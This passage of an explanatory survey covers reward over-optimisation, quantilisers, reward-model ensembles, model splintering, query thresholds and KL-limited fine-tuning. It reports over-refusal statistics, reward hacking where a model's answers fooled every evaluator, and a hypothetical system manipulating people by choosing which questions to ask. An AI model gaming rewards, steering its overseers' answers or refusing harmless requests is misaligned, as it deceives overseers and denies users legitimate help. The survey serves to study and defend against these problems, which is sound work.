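He also suggests that much less pessimism, without any doomsday model, may be enough to prevent some disasters. An agent might have one hypothesis that its reward depends on satisfying its operators, and another that it depends on which keys someone presses on a particular computer. Taking over the world to control the keyboard would score badly under the first hypothesis, so a pessimistic agent that considers both would avoid it. But the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's post, doubts that any method that ignores the details of human values can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough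 to replace other systems.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

We could instead tell an agent to stop searching when it finds a good enough plan. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first good enough plan might still be extreme. If an agent has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, it may first think of making as many as physically possible.

Jessica Taylor's alternative is the quantiliser. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market but does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would rank ordinary trading strategies by expected profit and choose one at random from the top fraction $q$.

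Let $b(a)$ be the ordinary probability of action $a$. A quantiliser gives each of the best actions a probability of $b(a)/q$ and never takes the others. So for any cost $c(a)$ that can't be negative,

$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_b[c].$$

If one ordinary strategy in 100,000 causes a crash and $q$ is 1%, the probability of a crash is at most 1 in 1,000. This is the same kind of guarantee as a limit of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of unnaturalness. An agent that always chooses the most profitable strategy has no such guarantee, because that strategy could cause a crash.

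The guarantee assumes that ordinary actions do little harm on average. This is most plausible for actions that people often take, since designers would probably notice if one were harmful, although imitating people has its own problems. The guarantee also applies to a single choice, and it weakens when harm depends on a series of choices, as in the example with many burritos.

Taylor and colleagues think the main difficulty is choosing the ordinary actions, because a random ordinary action has to be safe and a random action from the top 1% has to solve the task. If only one safe plan in a million would solve the task, $q$ would need to be about one in a million for the agent to succeed reliably. The limit on the expected cost would then be a million times the ordinary cost.

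### When should the agent be cautious?

Armstrong objects that an agent can't work out from $\beta$ or $q$ when to be cautious. We know roughly what happens at the extremes, where the agent either optimises without restraint or achieves very little. The best setting is somewhere between them, but it depends on facts about the reward function's errors that we don't know.

The chatbot from the over-optimisation example illustrates this. Its reward model greatly overrated one worthless kind of answer out of 100,000. The table shows the average true quality of its answers if the chatbot quantilises, with one such kind and with 1,000.

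| Fraction $q$ | One overrated kind | 1,000 overrated kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0 |

Setting $q = 1\%$ is almost ideal in one case and useless in the other. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because when 1% of ordinary answers are overrated, a quantiliser with this setting may choose them every time.

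*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests a partial answer, choosing $q$ from a bound on the learned goal's errors. If the average error over ordinary answers is $\epsilon$, the average error over the quantiliser's answers is at most $\epsilon/q$. In the example with one overrated kind, $q$ should be at least 0.1% to keep this average to at most 0.1. With 1,000 overrated kinds, the average error over ordinary answers is already 0.1, so $q$ has to be 100% and the chatbot shouldn't optimise at all.

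This is a good reply where we can measure the errors, but ruling out rare ones takes a lot of checking. To show with 95% confidence that at most one ordinary answer in 100,000 is overrated, a person would have to check about 300,000 random answers and find none that were overrated. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of answers they checked.

Armstrong's other example is an agent that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. If the button launches them, the agent should leave it alone, but if it cancels a launch, the agent should perhaps press it. A general preference for caution doesn't distinguish between these situations.

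One proposal is to make the agent cautious where its old goal no longer determines what to do because different ways of extending it disagree. A robot could then plan normally on dirt and grass, where the candidate rewards agree, and slow down or ask for guidance when it reaches lava, where they don't. This seems more sensible than applying the same caution everywhere, but it won't help if all the candidates make the same mistake or if the agent never considers the correct one.

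### What should happen after the agent notices?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, considers what an agent should do after it detects such a problem. He distinguishes confusion, in which two parts of the agent's model that have worked well make opposite predictions, from conflict, in which some parts of a plan have a high predicted reward and others a very low one. He thinks a system could detect both fairly easily, but is less sure what it should do next, especially about confusion.

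When candidate rewards disagree, an agent could judge a plan by its worst part, so that one bad part is enough to reject it. An agent that used the average instead might accept a plan with one terrible part if the rest were attractive enough. Another option is to pause the agent, show a person its thoughts for and against the plan, and have it learn from the person's choice. This requires tools that can translate the agent's internal state into something a person can understand.

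Both proposals need a threshold. If the agent reacts to every small conflict, it will never do anything, but if the threshold is too high, it may miss the important cases. A veto also needs an acceptable default for when every plan has a serious objection. Byrnes suggests doing nothing, at least until we trust the system. But doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, a self-driving car that stops in fast traffic could cause a crash. A commenter on the proposal suggests the agent could preserve its options while it gathers information and talks to the people involved, although this gives it more freedom to cause harm.

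### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, researchers often get their candidate reward functions from an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained for the same task. They can average the models' scores, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scores vary. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that a single formula connects these methods:

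$$\tilde r = -\tau \log E\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The expectation is over the possible rewards, $r$, and a smaller $\tau$ means more pessimism. As $\tau$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the average, and as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the worst case. The first two terms of its expansion give the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

In the lava example, the effective cost of the short route is 8.86 with $\tau = 1{,}000$, about 10.1 with $\tau = 100$, and about 102 with $\tau = 1$. The agent switches to the safe route when $\tau$ falls below about 107. The formula makes the choice clearer, but someone still has to set $\tau$, which determines how pessimistic the agent is.

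Averaging reward models has theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward function is close enough to the true one over the original model's answers, improvements in the learned reward carry over to the true reward. It then derives how quickly an average of several reward models approaches the true reward.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each model has a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The total error then has a standard deviation of 0.5 for one model, 0.36 for the average of four and 0.303 for the average of 100. Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.3, and the shared error won't show up as disagreement between them.

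*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining reward models substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the training labels contained random mistakes. But it cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that asking people about cases where the models disagreed worked no better than asking about random cases. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because all the models started from the same language model.

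The more recent *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on other models' judgements of its answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the ensemble's reward continued to rise. The model had apparently learned to produce bad answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

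More varied models should help, since the reward models in *Helping or Herding?* disagreed most when their pretraining differed. But *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often take more compute to train or use. To reduce the compute needed, researchers have tried having several small output layers share one network. The outputs are then more likely to share errors, because they all depend on the same features.

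Other methods add a penalty for unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies one when a system generates several answers and chooses the best. The penalty should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, so that the adjusted score is never above the true quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features in the reward model differ from those of the original language model's answers. A difference counts for more in a direction where the original answers varied little. If one feature had a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.1, a difference of 0.5 would count as 0.5 standard deviations in the first and 5 in the second.

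These penalties don't address errors on ordinary answers. In the chatbot example, the overrated kind of answer was as common in training as every other kind, so penalising unusual answers would not lower its score relative to the others.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either an ensemble of reward models or the human annotators disagree among themselves. Annotator disagreement could catch some cases that the ensemble misses, because the reward models may all learn the majority's view of a question that divides people. The method would still miss a mistake that the models and the annotators all make.

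Caution during one stage of training can even cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on fixed data, with a penalty for departing from a reference model, and then on a reward model's scores of their new answers. The paper reports that a stronger penalty in the first stage made reward hacking worse when the second stage led to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. Researchers usually assume that a stronger penalty makes the second stage safer.

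## How should a concept carry over to a new model of the world?

An agent that becomes cautious where its candidate rewards disagree has to notice when its old goal stops giving a clear answer. This often happens because the world, or the agent's picture of it, has changed since someone defined the goal. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because this was easy to check and the other signs of death always went with it. Then surgeons learned to replace a patient's heart. A police system that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing patients who had survived.

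Most everyday concepts stand for a bundle of features that normally occur together. When a richer model of the world includes cases where some of those features occur without the others, there are several incompatible ways to continue the concept. Armstrong calls this model splintering. Franklin and colleagues think that only mathematically defined concepts are immune to it. Carrying over any other concept means keeping as much of its old meaning as possible.

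### Models and refinements

Armstrong's formalism describes a model of the world as $M = (F, E, Q)$. $F$ is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. $E$ is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values the model is meant to cover. $Q$ gives probabilities that let us infer some features from others. For the gas, $Q$ comes from the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure when we know the other three.

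A new model, $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$, is a refinement of $M$ if a function $q$ translates its environments back into those of $M$. Every old environment must have at least one counterpart in the new model, and may have many. The new model's predictions, translated back, must also be at least as good as the old model's.

For one mole of gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar, whatever the gas. The more accurate van der Waals equation gives 25.5 bar for helium and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. $q$ discards which gas is in the container, so it translates both cases into the same environment in the old model.

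The new model may also contain environments with no old counterpart. If $E^*_0$ is the set of environments that do have one, a refactoring of the old reward function $R$ is any new reward function $R^*$ such that

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0.$$

A refactoring therefore matches the old reward function in every environment where the old one applied. The equation doesn't constrain refactorings in other environments, so two of them can differ there.

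### Bleggs and rubes

Armstrong illustrates this with an example from Yudkowsky about a factory that handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. Suppose the old reward function counts red objects, and a new model also keeps track of texture, shape and glow. We can then write

$$R^* = \alpha\,\text{red} + \beta\,\text{smooth} + \gamma\,\text{cube} + \delta\,\text{dark}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta = 1,$$

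where each feature is 1 if an object has it and 0 if not. Every rube scores 1 and every blegg scores 0, so any weights that add up to 1 give a refactoring. The table shows how four of them score two new objects, both of which stay dark at night.

| Weights for red, smooth, cube, dark | Rube | Blegg | Furred red cube | Smooth blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
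| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −1, ½, 1, ½ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The refactoring in the last row penalises redness, but this does no harm while the factory handles only rubes and bleggs. Even if the system could see only an object's colour, it would infer from $Q$ that a red object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube, and would still count it as a rube. But an agent that maximised this reward would paint every rube blue if it could, because a smooth blue cube scores twice as much.

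Adding detail to a model doesn't always cause splintering. If the new model distinguishes red from reddish purple, and some rubes are reddish purple, the refactorings still agree about every rube and blegg. The refactorings disagree only when the model gives some probability to an object that mixes the features, such as a furred red cube.

### Which refactorings are natural?

Suppose the only new object is another ordinary rube (a red cube). "Count the red objects" and "count the red objects except that one" both agree with the old reward function on all the old objects but disagree about the new one. If we allow grue-like exceptions, any new object will splinter every concept, and so will the passing of a few seconds, because an exception can also depend on the time.

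Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which roughly agree with the old reward function where it applied and have a simple description in the new model's features. A technical companion, *model splintering formalism*, defines splintering as the lack of a unique natural refactoring.

What counts as simple depends on the features, as it did for classifiers. Armstrong notes that it matters a lot whether a new feature is the temperature or the difference from a standard temperature. An exception for the standard temperature is shorter to state using the difference, which is zero there, than using the temperature, which requires specifying a number.

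*Reward splintering for AI design* treats splintering as a matter of degree. It gives each candidate reward function $R_i$ a weight, $w_i$, for how simple it is and how well it fits the labelled data. If $V(R)$ is the highest expected reward an agent can get by maximising $R$, and the weights add up to 1, we can write the measure as

$$D = \sum_i w_i V(R_i) - V\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i\Big).$$

This is the reward lost by pursuing all the candidates at once. Suppose a robot has to put one object in the rube bin, and gives equal weight to two candidates, "red" and "smooth". If it can choose only between a furred red cube and a smooth blue one, it could score 1 on either candidate separately, but only 0.5 on the mixture, so $D = 0.5$. If an ordinary rube is also available, that rube scores 1 on both candidates and $D = 0$. The robot loses nothing from the disagreement as long as one of its options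 satisfies every candidate.

### Why the order of discoveries matters

Two natural refactorings in a row can give a result that would not be uniquely natural in one step. Suppose every red object in training is a cube and every blue one is an egg, but colour and shape are unrelated in the wider world. A system that at first notices only colour could go through two changes:

1. It moves to the wider world, still noticing only colour. The natural refactoring is to count red objects.
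2. It learns to notice shape. It is already counting red objects in a world where colour and shape vary separately, so the natural refactoring is still to count red objects.

If the system instead compares its final model with the training objects, "red" and "cube" fit equally well, so the reward function has splintered. The two-step route gives a confident answer only because the system happened to notice colour first. If it had noticed shape first, it would have counted cubes just as confidently. Armstrong therefore recommends that a system always check for splintering between its newest model and the original training environment.

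This can reveal features that neither the person nor the system detected during training. Suppose the system later learns to detect metals, and finds that all the training rubes contained palladium and all the training bleggs contained vanadium. If many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium, the training examples did not settle whether to classify those objects by their metal or by their other features. The system can discover this only if it still has the training objects, or records detailed enough to show which metals they contained.

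### One heir or several

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests that energy and inertial mass each had only one real successor when physicists moved from Newton's theory to relativity. By contrast, *model splintering formalism* uses inertial mass as an example of a concept that splinters.

Both descriptions have some merit. In Newton's theory, the mass of a system is the sum of the masses of its parts. Suppose two objects, each with a mass of 1 kilogram at rest, fly apart in opposite directions at 60% of the speed of light. In special relativity, their rest masses still add up to 2 kilograms, but the mass of the whole system is 2.5 kilograms. At 30 metres per second, the two figures would differ by about one part in 200 trillion, so ordinary measurements gave physicists no reason to distinguish them. Armstrong says that concepts in physics may seem to have single successors partly because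 physicists discarded the alternatives.

The everyday concept of temperature can carry over to at least two concepts in a new model of the world. One is the physical quantity, which physicists define as the rate at which energy changes with entropy. The other is how hot something feels. A metal railing and a wooden bench can have the same physical temperature on a cold morning, but the railing feels colder.

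Honour has many features, including reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and the right to go before others. People in a society where these occurred together would probably have thought of honour as one definite thing. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had programmed a machine to increase honour. As these features stopped occurring together, the machine would have had to choose which of them to increase, and Homer's examples would not have determined the choice.

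How a concept carries over matters more when it defines a goal than when it only describes something. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers whether people who can't form new memories can be truly happy. If we only want to describe these people, we can split "happiness" into two words and lose nothing. But if an agent's goal is to increase happiness, a definition that excludes them would allow it to sacrifice their wellbeing to other goals.

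Learning more can also reunite concepts. The same article describes an AI system that works as both a police officer and a social worker, with rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy. These rewards never conflict in training, so the system hasn't learned how to combine them when they later do. But it might infer that its programmers rewarded both because they approved of both. Their approval could then serve as a more general goal, although it might splinter too.

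### Unexpressed and undefined preferences

When natural refactorings conflict, a person may already know which one is right. If the factory sorts rubes for their palladium, the manager can say immediately what to do with a furred red cube that contains palladium. The manager already had this preference but hadn't expressed it, so one question is enough to learn it.

Other preferences are undefined. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. Most people have never worked this out, and several answers could fit everything else they believe. Their answer may then depend on how the question is worded, in which case asking creates a preference instead of discovering one. A system could check for this by wording the question in several ways and comparing the answers.

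*Reward splintering for AI design* describes a hypothetical system that can predict how people will answer its questions. One question would produce answers supporting one reward function, and another would produce answers supporting a very different one. By choosing which to ask, the system comes close to choosing its own reward function and getting people to approve it. Engineers could label examples of manipulative questions and train the system to avoid them. But if both questions count as honest, more advice can't settle which one to ask, and the system has to extrapolate by itself.

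One option is to compromise by using an objective with diminishing returns. Suppose an agent divides a budget between saving lives and preserving art, and isn't sure how much weight art should get. If it maximises a weighted sum of the two amounts, it spends everything on whichever has more weight. If it maximises a weighted sum of their logarithms, each gets a share of the budget equal to its weight, so art with a weight of 10% gets 10%. The exact weights then matter less, because any positive weights save some lives and preserve some art.

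Armstrong sees asking people as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks the harder problem is making sure that the candidates include a good continuation.

### Preserving what never varied

Just as the simplest rule for drinking water ignored lead, an agent trained to tell happy people from sad ones could ignore whether they are human and replace them with humanoid robots, since there were no robots in either group. Armstrong proposes that the agent should also try to preserve the features that were typical in training. In a simple version, it maximises

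$$R(e) + \alpha \log_2 Q(e),$$

where $Q(e)$ is the probability of situation $e$ in the training environment and $\alpha$ sets the importance of staying close to it.

Suppose an automatic taxi learns from recorded trips to the airport. On every trip, the passengers arrived alive, with their luggage and without police chasing them. A taxi that preserves these features will not just drive as fast as it can. But every taxi in the recordings was also yellow. If the taxi's model assigns a probability of one in a million each to a dead passenger and a blue taxi, both carry the same penalty of about $20\alpha$, so the penalty discourages killing the passenger no more than it discourages repainting the taxi.

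The method can also preserve things that nobody wants. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* mentions an extremely skilled AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after surgery at familiar levels. Suppose pain after ordinary operations follows a bell curve with an average of 6 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If the surgeon's technique would leave a patient with a pain level of only 1, raising it to 6 makes the outcome about 270,000 times as probable under the training distribution, which gains the agent about $18\alpha$.

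Engineers could let some features vary freely. In Armstrong's example, the records of successfully treated cancer patients show that they recovered and lived longer, but also that they complained of pain and paid more taxes. The engineers would tell the agent to preserve only the recovery and the longer life. They would also have to let the date vary, because everything the agent does after training happens on a new date. But each feature they free gives the agent another way to go wrong, and they must already know which features matter. Another option is to add robots to the training data as negative examples, so that the ordinary reward function distinguishes them from the positive examples.

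*AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* proposes that an agent learn what to preserve by observing what usually happens. In one simulated room, a conveyor belt carries sushi that someone has ordered, and the agent should not knock it off. In another, the belt carries a vase that will smash unless the agent removes it. A rule against changing things would protect the sushi but not the vase. An agent could do better if it learned that people usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put valuable vases on unsafe belts. The first version is expected to be far too conservative, and the plan is to loosen its restrictions gradually while keeping the good behaviour. The paper is a research plan and reports no results.

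### Does the model have to change?

A critic of the formalism describes a classifier that sorts small pictures into cats and dogs. All its training pictures show black cats or white dogs, so it learns to tell them apart by colour. A picture of a white cat is out of distribution, but the classifier's features are still the same pixels and its model has not changed. The critic concludes that a learner goes out of distribution because of the inputs it receives, while splintering can also happen because the learner revises its own model.

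The *model splintering formalism* covers the white cat, because it counts a larger set of environments as a refinement even when the features stay the same. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong puts a car painted a new colour and a revolution in physics on the same continuum. That seems a reasonable description of both, but it doesn't help the classifier detect that anything has changed. The critic's distinction also matters for prevention, since engineers can monitor a system's surroundings in one case and restrict how it revises its features in the other.

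A learner can change its whole theory of the world without any sign of splintering. An idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis would move from classical to quantum physics by updating its probabilities, as it does after every observation. Nothing in the calculation would show that its goals might need restating.

The critic suggests avoiding the problem by defining the reward function only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, since every later model can keep these features. The definition would then stay fixed, but an agent could satisfy it by fooling the sensors, as in the fake sandwich example.

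### When does an extrapolation go too far?

An unnatural exception is sometimes correct. Suppose the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them there, even though requiring natural rules was meant to exclude rules like "sort every rube except that one". The exception becomes natural if the robot's model includes the feature "on display". Without that feature, the robot would find a simple, unique continuation of its goal and empty the case.

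In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raises the opposite problem: the world constantly produces new features that don't matter. For example, the record of Bitcoin transactions keeps getting longer. One candidate reward function could favour a high bank balance whatever the record's length, while another could favour a high balance up to today's length and a low one after that, so no compromise would satisfy both. Armstrong agrees that splintering happens all the time and that mixing candidates doesn't work when they conflict directly. He would exclude the second candidate partly because it is more complex, but mainly because human values don't normally reverse for no reason and people don't want theirs to.

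This reply seems right, but it uses knowledge of human values to decide which continuations are natural, and that knowledge may have to be quite specific. For example, a robotic surgeon could turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would still be a good diamond. Moving or rotating either of them does no harm, so we can't use the simplicity of a geometric change to judge whether it is safe.

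Asking a person might not help with the dog, because someone who had never heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed would probably call it healthy, and might find nothing wrong even after an autopsy. A defender of automatic extrapolation replies that some new cases must be safe to label under fairly weak assumptions, such as cases whose labels follow logically from the training examples. A system that labelled only these cases would avoid the mistake, but it might also refuse to say whether the mirrored diamond is still a diamond.

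### Later work on continuity

Armstrong has also expressed the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the translations between them. He lists several weaknesses of this version, including that it doesn't integrate features well and that transitions between models are not easy to understand. In the AXRP interview, he says it is general enough to describe toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He thinks experiments will have to show whether it is useful as more than a thinking tool.

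*Concept Modulation Models* (June 2026) supports the view that continuity needs outside assumptions. It shows mathematically that two models that agree about observed attributes are guaranteed to agree about unseen ones only under structural assumptions linking the unseen attributes to the observed ones. Suppose a concept has three numerical components, and the observed attributes vary only the first two. The two models' versions of those two components must match, up to a linear transformation and a shift, but their versions of the third can differ.

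*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) measures whether a network represents a concept consistently across different kinds of setting. It looks for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to changing the concept from one value to another, and tests whether the direction found in one setting also works in each of the others. The fragmentation score is the share of these tests in which the direction does no better than a random baseline.

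With four regimes there are 12 tests, so three failures would give a score of 0.25. A test counts as a failure unless the advantage over the baseline is statistically clear, so a small sample can make a concept look more fragmented than it is.

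## Which of these properties conflict?

No system can have all of these properties in full. A learner that accepts only cases close to its examples will reject many good ones, and one that refers every doubtful case to a person will take up a lot of that person's time. How much this matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When is a question worth asking?

In the number game, the size principle gave 7 a 98.6% chance of belonging to the category, 9 a 60.1% chance and 21 a 3.8% chance. Chow's rule is to choose the response with the lowest expected loss. It comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, including *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

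Suppose a wrong yes costs $a$, a wrong no costs $b$ and a query costs $q$. If a case has a probability $p$ of being positive, saying yes has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, saying no has an expected cost of $pb$, and asking always costs $q$. The learner should therefore say yes when

$$p > 1 - \frac{q}{a},$$

say no when $p < q/b$, and ask in between. Chow's original version treated all errors as equally bad. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, sets out the version with unequal costs.

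If a wrong yes costs 10, a wrong no costs 1 and a query costs 0.2, the two thresholds are 98% and 20%.

| Number | Probability | Expected cost of yes | Expected cost of no | Cost of asking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98.6% | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 9 | 60.1% | 3.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 21 | 3.8% | 9.62 | 0.04 | 0.20 | No |

If the penalty for a wrong yes is 100, the learner needs a probability above 99.8% to say yes, so among the numbers up to 100 it has to ask about five (7, 9, 11, 15 and 17) instead of two (9 and 15). A larger penalty for a wrong no also leads to more questions. If the penalty is 10 for both kinds of error, the lower threshold falls to 2%, and the learner has to ask about 41 more odd numbers, including 21, as well as 9 and 15.

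These counts are for a learner that considers each number separately, but one answer often settles several cases. All four rules give 9 and 15 the same label, so a label for 9 is also a label for 15. Suppose the penalty for a query is 1 and the penalty for a wrong no is still 1. For 9 alone, saying no has an expected penalty of 0.60, which is less than the penalty for asking. If the learner has to label both numbers, saying no twice has an expected penalty of 1.20, so it should ask once. Chow's rule applies to one case at a time, so it can undervalue a question. The limit on a KWIK learner's abstentions also depends on one answer settling several cases.

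### When caution is cheap

A system loses little by being cautious when it can easily try something else. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Their language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier rejected any proposal in which a character seemed to be injured, and the model tried again until one passed, up to 100 times.

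To make the classifier conservative, the team trained it to treat every passage that people had labelled "Unsure" as containing an injury. They also set the threshold so that a sentence passed only if its score for injury was below about 0.2%. The share of continuations with an injury fell from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. The 0.003% estimate is very uncertain, because the classifier missed only two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set.

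The classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this hardly affected the stories. People comparing filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The model could replace a rejected sentence with another, so a wrong rejection usually only added some computing time. The model needed between 2 and 2.5 attempts for each accepted sentence, and ran out of attempts on at most 13 of 5,000 prompts.

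The low failure rate applied only to ordinary stories. People who deliberately reworded descriptions of injuries could still get them past the filter, although training the filter on such attacks roughly doubled the time they needed.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can't replace a user's request with a different one, so when it wrongly refuses a harmless request, the user goes without an answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. Developers call such refusals over-refusal.

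Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that after ordinary safety training, a model refused outright 39.9% of the difficult but harmless prompts on one benchmark, up from 26.2%, and 12.2% on another, up from 2.9%.

Current commercial models show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares four models on their own and in the Claude.ai app, where they receive extra instructions.

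| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests: alone | In the app | Refusals of harmless requests: alone | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

In the app, all four models gave fewer harmful responses and refused more harmless requests. The extra instructions may not explain the whole change, because the models' reasoning settings also differed.

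For Opus 5, the change prevents 22 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and adds about 4 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If one in 1,000 of the sensitive requests these tests represent is harmful, the change is justified only if a harmful response is at least 170 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal.

This trade-off doesn't have to appear when comparing different models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. These are some of their results on one benchmark.

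| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Complied with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can make fewer of both. Qwen refused fewer harmless requests than Airavata and also complied with fewer harmful ones, so Airavata's many refusals were not needed to reach its level of safety. The figures for harmful compliance are less reliable than those for refusals, because they depended considerably on which language model judged the answers.

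Many unnecessary refusals may come from a rule that is too simple. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the harmful prompts used in safety training also contain harmless wording, and models learn to refuse in response to either. "Refuse anything that mentions killing" is a short rule that could fit many such examples. A more conservative concept of "harmful request" would exclude the question about the Python process, so the model would answer it, but a more conservative concept of "safe request" would also exclude the question and lead to a refusal. We therefore have to decide which label a classifier should apply sparingly before we can say that it should be conservative.

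Higher stakes can justify more false alarms, as Chow's rule implies. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had chosen "a wider safety margin" for its cybersecurity filters because the model was more capable in that area. The filters were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

### Staying close to an imitation

Developers often train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network to predict what people write, then train it to earn a higher reward while limiting how far it moves from the original network. This limit looks conservative because the original network imitates people. Developers usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

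*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail when the network only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to be sure and gives pressing it a 1% chance. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An agent that always presses the button diverges from the imitator by 4.6 nats, which a moderate limit would allow. Its divergence from the person is infinite, because the person never presses the button.

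A preference for simplicity makes the problem worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that starts with every computable model of the person and uses a simplicity prior. Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any model of the person that fits everything so far, and write a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens. After that, the variant does whatever earns close to the highest possible reward.
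2. Count the extra bits, $\Delta$, needed to describe the variant. They cover the event, the reward function, and a procedure for finding a policy with a high enough reward.
3. The simplicity prior gives the variant at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original model. Both made the same predictions before $E$, so no evidence from that time can change this ratio.
4. The imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ once $E$ has happened, and an agent can adopt that policy with a divergence of about $\Delta$ bits or less.

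Written out, the limit in bits is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x)).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\xi$ is the imitator, $U$ is the reward function and $v$ is the reward the policy has to exceed. The imitator assigned probability $\xi(x)$ to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the search procedure.

If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, a one-time divergence of 30 bits is enough for the rest of the agent's life, because the agent then does exactly what the variant predicts. Over 10,000 actions, this averages 0.003 bits per action, which looks like almost perfect imitation. The policy could still be disastrous if the reward function is flawed.

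The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data helps only because the simplest events will already have happened, leaving more complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

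These variants have the same form as the doomsday models that made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cautious. That agent planned for the worst plausible model, so a small probability of disaster could stop it from acting. The agent here looks for the most rewarding behaviour that is possible under the imitator, so it can take an action even if the imitator assigns that action only a small probability.

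### A teacher who says nothing

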